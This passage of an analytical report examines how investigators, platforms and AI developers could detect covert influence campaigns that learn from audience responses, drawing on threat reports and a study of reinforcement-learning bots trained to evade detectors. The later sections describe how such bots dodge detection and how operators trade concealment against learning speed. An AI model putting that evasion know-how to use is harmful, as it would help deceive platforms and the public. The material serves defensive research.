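A planted response can teach a campaign to be more effective. The investigator should therefore use planted responses only to favor one harmless message over another, such as one of two accurate arguments with a similar tone, and never to reward falsehoods, threats or hatred. It also helps to set a maximum number of planted responses in advance and stop as soon as the result is clear.

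Bystanders are harder to protect. A single vote can influence a Reddit post's final score, so planted likes may expose more people to a campaign's replies. Decoy accounts can draw real users into arguments with people who don't exist. Delaying likes is milder because it adds no false content, but it still affects how posts rank if the ranking uses the displayed numbers.

The investigator may also be wrong about who runs the accounts. If real activists run them, the investigator will have secretly manipulated the political speech of people who never agreed to take part. Reddit users objected to similar treatment in the Zurich experiment. Before anyone plants a response, the investigator should have evidence of deception, and an independent ethics board should review the plan.

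Most large platforms ban fake accounts and fake engagement, so an outsider who plants likes without permission would break the same rules as the campaign. Collecting people's political opinions through decoys may also violate privacy law in some countries. A government agency that secretly altered the response to its own citizens' political posts would face serious free-speech objections, even if it suspected a foreign state was behind the posts. A platform has more freedom to experiment on its own service, but showing false counts could breach its promises to users or consumer-protection law. An outside researcher's safest option is usually to design the experiment, register the predictions publicly or with a third party, and ask the platform to run it.

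## What platform records can show

A platform can often look for a feedback loop without planting any responses, because it already records things that outsiders have to guess, such as how many people saw each message. Platforms have published a fair amount about using telemetry to group accounts, but much less about using it to detect learning.

### Grouping accounts by shared infrastructure

An operator with thousands of accounts has a limited number of machines and often has to use the accounts on the same targets by a deadline. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram to detect such accounts by exploiting both constraints.

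SynchroTrap matches two accounts' actions if they share a network address or a target, such as a page, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then divides the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions. Suppose two accounts each log in ten times in a week from the same server, and six of one account's logins match six of the other's. Counting each matched pair once, they have 14 distinct logins between them, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The system links accounts that are similar enough and looks for large clusters.

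In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. For the three kinds of action where the researchers could make a comparison, Facebook's other defences had missed between 76% and 98% of these accounts.

That test didn't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. To protect ordinary users, Facebook also discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. The hypothetical campaign has exactly 200, so its cluster would be discarded if the system failed to link just one of its accounts.

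Innocent people also share network addresses, for example in an office or a university. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (@Scale, 2016) describes LinkedIn software that first grouped accounts with shared characteristics, then scored each group as benign or malicious.

Readers' responses don't affect which servers a campaign uses, so a list of accounts grouped this way should stay stable while the messages change.

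### Records that could reveal learning

Most other ways of using telemetry to detect learning are inferred from how a feedback loop works, and platforms don't appear to have described them publicly. Creation dates and recovery details, such as a backup phone number, could show that lessons from some accounts are being applied to others. Suppose the operator opens 50 new accounts after a two-week test, and all of them use the fairness framing from their first reply. These accounts had no responses of their own to learn from, so the framing must have come from elsewhere, either the earlier test or another source such as the client.

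X uses traces of automation to remove accounts. Social Media Today reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has warned that the company will probably suspend an account, and any associated accounts, if no human is tapping the screen. In October 2026, X added a test of whether humans run suspect profiles, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026).

X has also restricted its API, the interface through which outside software can post and collect data. Since February 2026, an account can reply through the API only if the original poster has mentioned that account or quoted one of its posts, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. The hypothetical campaign's unsolicited replies would break that rule. To send them, the campaign's operator would have to hire people or make software use X's app or website as a person would, which might leave more traces.

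Those traces, combined with session times, could suggest how the operator updates the campaign. If the mix of framings changes at 3 a.m. with no sign of a human user, software probably changed it. If it changes only during office hours, shortly after someone opens the accounts' statistics, a person may be editing the prompts.

A platform can also test whether a campaign learns from some private rewards, such as clicks. With complete click records, it might need only five choices to show that a campaign follows clicks, while an outsider relying on likes would need about 150. Encryption may hide the text of private messages, but the platform can usually still see how many replies an account receives and when.

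Deletions and edits can reveal which results the operator considers failures. If the accounts regularly delete replies that drew no response within a day but keep similar replies that did well, someone or something is checking the responses. Ordinary users also delete posts that get little response, so the platform should check whether supposedly unrelated accounts use the same cut-off. The platform's copies of deleted messages would also fill the gaps in data that outsiders collected after the deletions.

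### Why impressions matter

An impression is one display of a message to a user. Without impression counts, an investigator can't tell whether a message drew few responses because readers disliked it or because hardly anyone saw it.

Suppose the hypothetical campaign posts 7,000 replies with each framing over two weeks. The fairness replies draw 350 favourable answers and the cost replies draw 280. But the platform's ranking algorithm shows the fairness replies 140,000 times and the cost replies only 70,000 times. The cost framing therefore does better per view, with a favourable response rate of 0.40% compared with 0.25% for fairness.

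An operator who counts answers would choose the fairness framing, while one who divides answers by views would choose the cost framing. View counts can therefore help the platform work out which reward signal the operator is using. They can also show when the platform caused a change in the campaign. If a spam filter hides most of the campaign's fairness replies and the campaign then drops that framing, it has adapted to a fall in answers caused mostly by the filter rather than by readers' opinions.

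### When accounts read their own metrics

An operator who learns from responses on a platform has to collect them. Opening an account's statistics page or requesting response counts through the API should leave a record. The platform could compare these records with later changes in the messages.

Regular collection of engagement numbers is weak evidence of learning by itself, because shops, politicians and many ordinary users check theirs too. So is a synchronised change in messages, which could come from a client's order or a new model version. Finding both is stronger evidence, because one explanation has to account for both. A client's order doesn't explain why software fetched the like counts of all 200 accounts the night before the change. A marketing tool that produces weekly reports would explain the fetching, but not why 200 supposedly unrelated people changed their argument the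 next morning.

Timing adds little evidence if the software reads the counts every hour, because any change will come within an hour of a reading. Irregular readings are more useful. Suppose the software collects the counts on six irregular days out of 20, and the mix of framings shifts on the day after each reading and at no other time. If the shifts were equally likely to follow any six of the 20 days, the probability of a perfect match would be 1 in 38,760. A shared routine could still explain the match, for instance if the staff read the figures and receive the client's orders at the same meetings. The platform should also check that each shift favours the framing that was ahead in the figures.

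### X's campaign against chatbot spam

In July 2026 Bier posted live updates for about 24 hours on X's fight against automated replies. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people. Bier said most of them posted generic commentary about AI to attract followers and then paid promotion deals from AI companies. He also said that 99.99% of spam on X is motivated by money.

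One spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Some spammers began generating replies with Grok, the chatbot from X's parent company, and X blocked that too. Bier said X now responds within 12 to 18 hours, whereas such problems would have lasted for months at Twitter.

That spammer was adapting to X's enforcement, and the 40 changes provide no evidence of learning from readers. A platform can distinguish adapting to enforcement from learning from readers by comparing the date of each change with its record of blocks, which outsiders seldom have. Bier's posts gave few details of how X identified the accounts, and no error rate. One user reported that X had wrongly flagged their account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review.

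Fast enforcement also makes it harder to study how campaigns learn. If X suspends a campaign within 18 hours, nobody will see how it would have responded to the results of a two-week test. Early suspension is usually better for users, but a platform can remove many learning campaigns without finding out that they were learning.

### What telemetry misses

A campaign can collect responses on one platform and use them on another. If the operator tests two framings in Facebook advertisements and then posts only the winner on X, Meta has a record of the test but no obvious sign of the covert campaign, which runs on X. Testing through private surveys creates a similar gap. An operator can also copy public like counts from web pages without logging in, which makes it hard to connect the copying with the campaign's accounts.

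Real accounts are harder to group than fake ones, because their owners have their own devices, addresses and histories. In a sample of accounts that SynchroTrap caught promoting malicious apps, about 64% were real accounts that attackers had hijacked with malware or by tricking the owners into giving up access, and 29% were fake. SynchroTrap could catch the hijacked accounts because they acted together, but it would have much less activity to match if a campaign rented real accounts and had each one post occasionally.

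Even with perfect records, learning is hard to detect when an operator rarely changes approach. An operator who does so once every three months makes only five choices in 15 months.

### What outsiders can obtain

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers one route to public data and another to non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The non-public data can include exposure logs and moderation records, according to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026), and personalised recommendation histories, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. In August 2026, the EU added Reddit, where the Zurich experiment took place, to its list of very large platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so these rules now apply to it.

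The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained data. Regulators had still not approved any applications in mid-September, according to notes from a conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

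Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. Prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election, their team applied on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content. The answer took about 80 working days, and the application failed five of seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data requested. The team couldn't prove its members were eligible researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority that made the decision. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that they applied before they were ready, and advise others to involve their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start.

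Eighty working days is 16 weeks, longer than the ten weeks an investigator with complete public data would need to watch five tests. This route is therefore better for studying past campaigns than live ones, provided the platform has kept the logs. Researchers also have to apply to each platform separately, which makes loops that cross platforms especially hard to study. Bruns reports that the catalogues in which platforms must list their data are still superficial. An applicant may therefore have to guess whether a platform records who reads which statistics.

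Researchers have also had difficulty getting access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing such access (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In May 2024 X had accepted only 4.7% of applications. The access it did grant was equivalent to a commercial package costing at least $5,000 a month, and at that price a ten-week study needing three months of data would cost $15,000. The Commission also told X to stop using its contract terms to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public pages automatically.

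The European Commission announced a settlement of these demands in July 2026 (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). Tech Policy Press reports that X promised free access, faster decisions and explicit permission for eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, considered the plan inadequate overall.

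Other tools have closed or have important limits. In 2024, Meta shut CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts, but researchers need approval and do much of their analysis inside a controlled system. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research interface as mysteriously incomplete and buggy. Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their own platform data, which might reveal some of the messages people saw, but only for those who took part.

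Since November 2025, X has also shown the country or region where it believes each account is based. A label naming a different country can help expose someone posing as a local voter, though travel or a virtual private network, which hides a user's real network address, can make the label misleading. The labels provide no evidence about whether a campaign is learning from its audience.

### The minimum data for an outside team

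An outside team could run the main observational tests with the data listed in the first five rows of the table. The data in the last row would strengthen the case that the operator used the results.

| Data | Why the team needs it | Available to outsiders now |
|---|---|---|
| A stable code for each account, with dates of suspensions and visibility limits | To track the same accounts and rule out enforcement as the cause of a change | Account names are public; most enforcement dates aren't |
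| Every message, including deleted and edited versions, with its time and the post it answered | To identify framings and avoid losing the failures | Only messages collected before deletion |
| Impressions per message per day | To calculate response rates | Totals on some platforms |
| Likes, replies, reposts and link clicks per day, with the campaign's own accounts separated | To test which response the messages follow | Public totals, but not clicks |
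| Ordinary users' replies to the same posts | To allow for the news | Yes, within access limits |
| Times when accounts or linked software read their metrics | To show that the operator had the results before each change | No |

Bruns reports that platforms constantly run their own experiments on features and ranking, and that researchers have asked for data on those too. A ranking experiment might give one framing more views for a week and make the campaign appear to have found a more effective framing.

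### Privacy and commercial incentives

The team doesn't need names, network addresses or the text of private messages, which the platform could replace with codes and totals. But codes give only limited protection to someone whose public reply can be found with a search engine, and replies to a political campaign often reveal a person's politics. It would be safer for the team to send its analysis program to the platform and receive only the results, though the team would then have to trust the platform's list of accounts and its counts.

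Secrecy also makes an accusation harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to stop researchers from sharing non-public data outside their team, so other experts may be unable to repeat the analysis. That would be a serious weakness in a report accusing a government or company of running a campaign that learns from its audience.

Platforms have mixed reasons to help. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. When Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, Morris (2018) noted that the purge might lower its usage figures. But platforms also lose if bots drive users away. Cluley (2026) reports that X told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. A platform that suspends accounts may still have little interest in research, because it gets most of the commercial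 benefit from removing a campaign and almost none from establishing how the campaign learned.

Bruns notes that platforms have argued their data is too sensitive for researchers while selling data to customers. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough and propose that regulators require continuous detection of coordinated accounts, with public audits. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, so the auditors would need to be independent of both governments and platforms.

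## What AI developers can see

A company that runs a language model can see parts of a campaign that never reach a platform. Operators use models to plan, choose targets and write drafts, often before they post anything. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says this often lets it stop an operation early, but it can't see what happens once the operation goes live. It relies on public research and data from other companies to find out what happened to the posts.

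In the hypothetical campaign, the developer might have the prompt that asks for one reply about cost and one about fairness. An outsider would need to see many replies to infer that someone was comparing the two. But the developer wouldn't know which framing was doing better unless the operator gave the results to the model.

### Signs of a feedback loop

The clearest sign that a campaign is learning from its audience would be a prompt in which the operator lists earlier posts with their likes and replies and asks for more like the most popular ones. A script that downloads like counts and inserts them into the next prompt could also reveal this. An operator who only asks the model to tidy up a table of likes is measuring the campaign, but may never use the results to write new posts.

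Honest marketers make all these requests too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating text or modifying code. A developer therefore also needs evidence of deception, such as an instruction to pose as 200 local residents.

If the prompt includes figures on how audiences responded to the fairness and cost framings, the developer could run an experiment that outsiders can't. It would send the prompt to the same model many times, swapping the two framings' figures in half the runs. If the model mostly used the fairness framing when given the true figures and the cost framing when they were swapped, the audience's responses would be influencing the drafts. The experiment wouldn't require fake likes or deceiving bystanders. It wouldn't work if a person read the figures elsewhere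 and then edited the prompt.

In the 2026 cases below, the developers saw engagement counts, dashboards and a written plan to test messages. They don't report seeing requests to rewrite the posts that did best, or code that fed audience responses into the next prompt.

### Fine-tuning files

An operator who fine-tunes a model on a developer's service must give the developer the training file. The hypothetical campaign gets about 45 favourable answers a day while it splits its replies evenly. At that rate, it would take about 23 days to collect 1,024 successful replies, the number of training items El and Zou used for each task. The file might well pass screening for harmful content, because each reply is an ordinary argument about a local dispute.

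The developer could look up a sample of the file's texts online and count how many drew a favourable answer. About one in 20 would have done so if the operator had ignored the audience when choosing them. If nearly all did, someone probably selected them for that reason. A single file could still be a one-off, like the Zurich researchers' training on old comments, so a series of files, each containing the successes since the last one, would be much better evidence of a loop.

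None of Anthropic's nine cases, or the cases OpenAI published in February, June and August 2026, include such a file. This is only weak evidence that operators don't make them, since an operator who wants to fine-tune a model has good reason to do it privately.

### Anthropic's nine operations

In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report that describes nine influence operations. The company found seven through its own work and two through outside tips.

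| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Closest thing to feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Tip from the investigative project INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Scores for staff articles, with political criteria |
| About 70 fake news sites | Own investigations | None reported |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | Dashboards of likes and views |
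| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Internal detection | None reported |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda efforts | Own investigations | None reported |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Own investigations | None reported |
| AI agent shared by people linked to an Iranian opposition group | Own investigations | Live conversations and updated instructions |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | None reported |
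| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Own investigations | None reported |

The Malaysian platform had the best measurements. According to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company sold access to the platform, which managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The operator used Claude to build dashboards that tracked the likes and views the accounts generated for each target. The figure for one senior official was in the millions, but it came from the operator's own tools and Anthropic couldn't verify it.

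Those dashboards don't show that anyone changed a message because of the numbers. Some of the numbers weren't audience responses, because the operator could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A system that learned from those counts would be learning partly from its own bots' activity.

The network of fake news sites shows how easily someone could mistake other changes for learning. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting the same story with opposite political slants. The versions went to different audiences, so although this could look like an A/B test, the operator couldn't have separated the effect of the wording from that of the readership. Anthropic traced the sites to a French advertising agency and found that the sites' politics changed depending on who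 was paying.

The network's page about the Democratic Republic of Congo was its most shared in the first weeks, and the sites ran 318 articles about the country. Anthropic suspects they did so because one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, though it couldn't confirm who had commissioned the articles. An outsider might conclude that the operator was producing more of what readers shared.

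In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second program scheduled videos on YouTube a month ahead, which would have made the operator slow to react to viewers even if the operator was checking the results. Each account held only part of the record, so developers have to group accounts to see all of it.

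The Iranian opposition operation had a more likely place to store what it learned, because its shared agent kept long-term memory files. The operators updated these files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. If they had also recorded that one argument got more replies than another, every session that used the file would have had that information. Anthropic doesn't report that they did. The agent also impersonated a real activist in live conversations, but that alone isn't a feedback loop.

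In the Central African operation, the operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude which staff to keep and which to dismiss. This feedback could change what the radio station broadcast, but it did not come from listeners.

Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest genuine reach came through state media, including radio and television, which don't produce like counts for each message. Anthropic stopped several operations before they had built an audience, so, as with X's fast suspensions, there is no way to see whether the operators would have learned from its response.

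### OpenAI's cases in 2026

Some operators measured results mainly to report to their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 posts (under 0.3%) receiving more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI doesn't describe the user asking ChatGPT to write better posts based on those figures.

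The same operation did revise one message. It attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, with a clumsy Japanese hashtag, and in November 2025 a more idiomatic version appeared. OpenAI found one YouTube channel that used both, and thinks the same operators updated the hashtag. But no version of the video on that channel had more than four views, so the new wording more likely came from a more fluent Japanese speaker than from audience reactions.

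Another case in the February report shows that raw view counts can mislead. An operator linked to the pro-Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts were probably the main reason for the gap. An operator who copied the most-viewed tweet would have been responding more to the account's reach than to the tweet's wording.

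The clearest plan to learn from an audience came from one of the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI disclosed in June. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. According to OpenAI, they gave ChatGPT a work report that proposed combining ordinary Facebook activity with advertisements, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

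Neither the plan nor the code shows that they ran a test or used its results. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two clusters drew little or no visible engagement. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said that it wasn't familiar with OpenAI's research and that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*.

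In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts and replies, but not the articles on the institute's website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI couldn't determine how the Russian operators were related to the institute or to the real people in Israel who seemed to represent it.

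One operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what a group of Telegram channels had been posting or doing. The operator may have been checking progress, or just following channels in foreign languages. OpenAI doesn't say that the summaries included readers' responses or affected later posts.

The Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October also used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's reach at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, the first at that level that the company has disrupted. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operator therefore had results to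 learn from, but the reports went to an unknown superior, and staff have a reason to exaggerate their successes to a boss.

The Iranian operation disclosed at the same time placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Editors might have given it the most useful feedback, since their acceptances and rejections would show which pitches worked. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and prepare pitches, but mentions no changes based on editors' responses.

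### When the operator runs the model

Developers can see cases like these only when the operator uses their services. With an open-weight model, the whole feedback loop, including any fine-tuning, can run where the developer can't see it. The Chinese status reports claimed that teams in one province had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The New York Times investigation described earlier found whole campaigns run by agents built on open models.

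An operator may still use a closed model for office work. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi. Later that month, the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report included the campaign's hashtag, which helped OpenAI's investigators find posts that didn't appear to come from its models. A report that also listed the best-performing messages and the changes made in response could reveal a feedback loop running on a private model.

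Investigators can also look at what a campaign rents or buys. The fake news network registered its domains within ten weeks and hosted about 70 sites through a single deployment, which let Anthropic connect them to one operator. Payment records could link accounts, advertisements and rented computers to the same customer. Anthropic found that the operator of the UAE-directed campaign had also funded the accounts that amplified it, but didn't say what evidence showed this.

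Journalists and civil-society groups can supply evidence that technical records lack. In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner's reporting helped start Anthropic's review and independently confirmed who was involved. But names, servers and invoices only show who ran a campaign, not how it chose its messages. To prove that a private model learned from an audience, an investigator would probably need either its training logs, obtained from a leak or a seized computer, or an experiment with planted responses.

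### Sharing between companies

Developers and platforms mostly exchange indicators, details such as domain names, account names and network addresses that help others recognise the same operation. For example, Anthropic published some of the fake news sites' domains and the identifier of their shared deployment.

A tip from Meta helped OpenAI uncover an operation it called "No Bell". OpenAI found a ChatGPT account, probably in Russia, that was writing posts and articles about African politics. It matched some of the text to Facebook Pages posing as African news outlets, which Meta banned. OpenAI, but probably not Meta, could also see that the user sometimes pasted in Russian instructions, attributed to a manager, with edits and detailed comments on the articles. This is direct evidence that feedback changed the messages, but the feedback came from a manager rather than from readers.

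OpenAI doesn't say what was in Meta's lead or how long each step took, so its account gives little idea of how fast such sharing works. OpenAI also doesn't describe the comparison that would test for learning. To make it, the developer would need to send the platform the text and time of each draft, and the platform would need to add the time of each post and the responses it received. Together they could check whether the prompts changed after particular results came in.

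Matching drafts to posts takes some care because operators edit the text. For example, someone removed the em-dashes from a "No Bell" article before a Ghanaian website published it. A search for exact copies would have missed the article, so the companies would also have to look for near-copies.

Developers also need to warn each other, because operators move between services. OpenAI's tip about Kenya, which concerned a user who had returned to its platform after a ban, led Anthropic to an account that asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes another banned Russian operation that came back and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. If the operator of a learning campaign analysed responses with one company's model and wrote posts with another's, neither company would see the whole loop.

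Government could help connect these records, but the US government's cooperation with its state and industry partners was weakening before the November 2026 midterms, according to sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). US law also doesn't require the access to platform data that EU law gives researchers and regulators, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. For now, a joint test of prompts against responses would depend largely on companies choosing to run one.

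## How often detection is wrong

There seem to be no published error rates for tests of whether a covert campaign is learning from its audience. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on the easier question of whether people and software can spot bots already trained with reinforcement learning to spread a message undetected.

### Bots trained to avoid detection

In *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues (2025) ran four campaigns for five days on DartPost, a site made to resemble a social network. They recruited 225 people in the United States, 86 of whom actively participated. Each campaign used 20 bots, controlled by a single program, to promote one position, such as support for a 2% wealth tax. The program chose when each bot would post, like, follow or stay quiet. It was rewarded for gaining human followers and shifting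 the views that other accounts expressed, and penalized when the site's detector suspended a bot.

The researchers trained these programs on simulated users before the experiment. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, a later analysis of the same experiment, describes such bots as learning continuously but reports no further training during the five live days. The programs could react to events, such as by activating a reserve account after a suspension, but if their rules stayed fixed, they weren't learning. The results are therefore little help in judging how hard it is to catch a campaign while it is learning.

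At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accuracy. The later analysis pooled their lists, giving more weight to participants who were better at spotting bots, and compared the result with software. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that were bots, and recall is the share of bots the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
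|---|---|---|
| Pooled human reports | 0.672 | 0.513 |
| BotBuster, trained on other bots | 0.564 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 24B, a language model shown a few examples | 0.513 | 0.950 |
| RFS, trained on other bots (flagged every account) | 0.513 | 1.000 |
| RFS, retrained on the experiment's accounts | 0.739 | 0.708 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrained on the experiment's accounts | 0.709 | 0.793 |
| Retrained detectors combined | 0.831 | 0.675 |
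| Retrained detectors and human reports combined | 0.871 | 0.675 |

The human figures imply that participants caught 41 of the 80 bots and wrongly accused 20 of the 86 active people. These figures slightly overstate participants' accuracy, because the weights were based on each participant's performance in the same experiment. Flagging every account that anyone had reported gave a precision of only 0.575. Participants didn't improve over the five days, probably because nobody told them whether their reports were right. They were paid to look for bots, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

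Detection software trained on other bots did badly on the experiment's accounts. One version of BotBuster had a precision of 0.962 on the standard collection of bots used to train it, but 0.539 on these accounts. Investigators can't assume a detector's published accuracy will hold for a new campaign.

F1, which combines precision and recall, can hide a detector's failure to distinguish bots from people. The detector that flagged every account had an F1 of 0.678, higher than the 0.582 for human reports.

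Retraining helped a great deal, but each detector needed correct labels for four-fifths of the accounts before it could classify the rest. Nobody has those labels when a new campaign begins, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried a more realistic method, retraining the detectors each day on the accounts that participants had reported. This raised F1 by around 20% at best and sometimes lowered it.

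Combining retrained detectors with human reports gave the highest precision. The combination caught 54 bots and wrongly flagged 8 people, while the detectors alone caught 54 bots and wrongly flagged 11 people. A difference of three people is too small to show that human reports would help as much elsewhere. The paper's highest F1 score, 0.801, is for another way of combining the judgments. It is probably a mistake, because the precision and recall listed beside it give an F1 of about 0.74.

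### When the thing sought is rare

A detector that flags every account has a precision equal to the share of bots among the accounts. In this experiment that precision was 0.513, so about half the accounts evaluated were bots. (The paper gives the total as 305 accounts, but its figures for people fit a total of 166, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants.) Bots are much rarer in most places where an investigator would look.

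The best combination wrongly flagged 8 of 86 people (9.3%) as bots. On a site with 9,900 people and 100 bots, the same error rates would produce about 68 correct flags and 921 wrong ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would fall from 87% to 7%.

The same problem affects a search for campaigns that learn. The base rate is the share of examined campaigns that really have the property sought. If b is the base rate, s is the share of learning campaigns that a test catches (its sensitivity) and f is the share of other groups that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate), then

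precision = s b / [s b + f (1 − b)]

Suppose a platform has 10,000 clusters of similar accounts, and 10 of them are learning from their audiences. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would catch 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of the flagged clusters would be learning. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test would flag about 19 clusters, of which 9 would be learning, so an accusation would still be wrong about half the time.

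The figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real number. Showing that a test is as good as the second one would also be hard. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an investigator would have to run the test on about 3,000 clusters known not to be learning and get no false alarms. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because there are no confirmed covert campaigns of this kind to test on, and simulated ones may be easier to catch.

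An investigator can make each flag much more likely to be right by narrowing the search first. Suppose evidence of deception, such as shared devices behind supposedly separate people, reduces the 10,000 clusters to 100 and keeps 9 of the 10 that are learning. The test with a 5% false-positive rate would then flag about 8 learning clusters and 4 or 5 others, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be right. This is a good reason to look for deception before testing for learning, and doing so also excludes many lawful advertisers and political parties that learn from their audiences.

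### When several kinds of evidence agree

Several weak tests can together make a strong case. In the example of 10,000 clusters, the odds that any one cluster is learning start at 1 to 999. Each positive result multiplies those odds by s/f, which is 0.9/0.05, or 18. One positive test gives odds of 18 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. Two give 324 to 999, or 24%, and three give 5,832 to 999, or 85%. But requiring three positive results misses some real cases, since only about 7 of the 10 learning clusters would pass all three tests.

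This multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the second test repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms because a big news story triggered both. About 300 wrongly flagged clusters would remain alongside 8 correctly flagged ones, so precision after two tests would be less than 3% instead of 24%.

Agreement between detectors can be misleading. In the DartPost experiment, RFS and Mistral 24B gave the same verdict on 94.9% of accounts, but only because both flagged nearly everyone. People and software agreed on about half the accounts, and combining their verdicts helped because they made different mistakes. Disagreement isn't useful by itself, though, since verdicts chosen by coin flip would also match about half the time.

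Two tests that use the same list of accounts can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an investigator finds that a campaign's messages drift, and then that they follow the audience's responses. If the list wrongly includes ordinary people who are following the news, both findings may be wrong. Both may also be wrong if the same language model mislabels the framings for both tests. A platform's log of when the accounts read their like counts, or an AI developer's copy of the prompts, is more independent because it comes from a different system. Even then, the investigator should check that one company didn't start from the other's conclusions.

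### What it costs to hide

Operators can study detectors, so error rates measured on past campaigns may be too low for the next one. The programs in the DartPost experiment practised against RFS, a detector that uses features such as how often an account posts and how fast it gains followers. When trained on a recent collection of Twitter bots, RFS had a precision of 0.491, about the same as flagging accounts at random. Retraining raised its precision to 0.739, so an updated detector could still detect bots that had learned to evade an earlier one, at least when the researchers could tell it which accounts were bots.

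Hiding also usually makes a campaign slower or less reliable at learning from its audience. A campaign that posts less attracts less attention, but its tests take longer. If it waits before acting on a test result, the change is harder to link to that result, but the campaign keeps using the weaker message in the meantime. If it changes many things at once to blur the pattern, the operator also has more trouble telling which change worked.

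Kumar and colleagues found that their programs could balance influence against the risk of discovery, so evasion is still possible, though it slows learning. An operator with years to prepare for an election may accept that delay, but someone trying to influence a vote next month is much less able to slow down to avoid detection. A negative result is therefore better evidence against a fast, high-volume feedback loop than against a slow one.

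Publishing the exact cut-offs of a detection test helps campaign operators avoid it, but keeping the whole method secret leaves the accused unable to challenge it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and its measured error rates, but share the current cut-offs only with independent reviewers.

### The bots that supposedly fell silent

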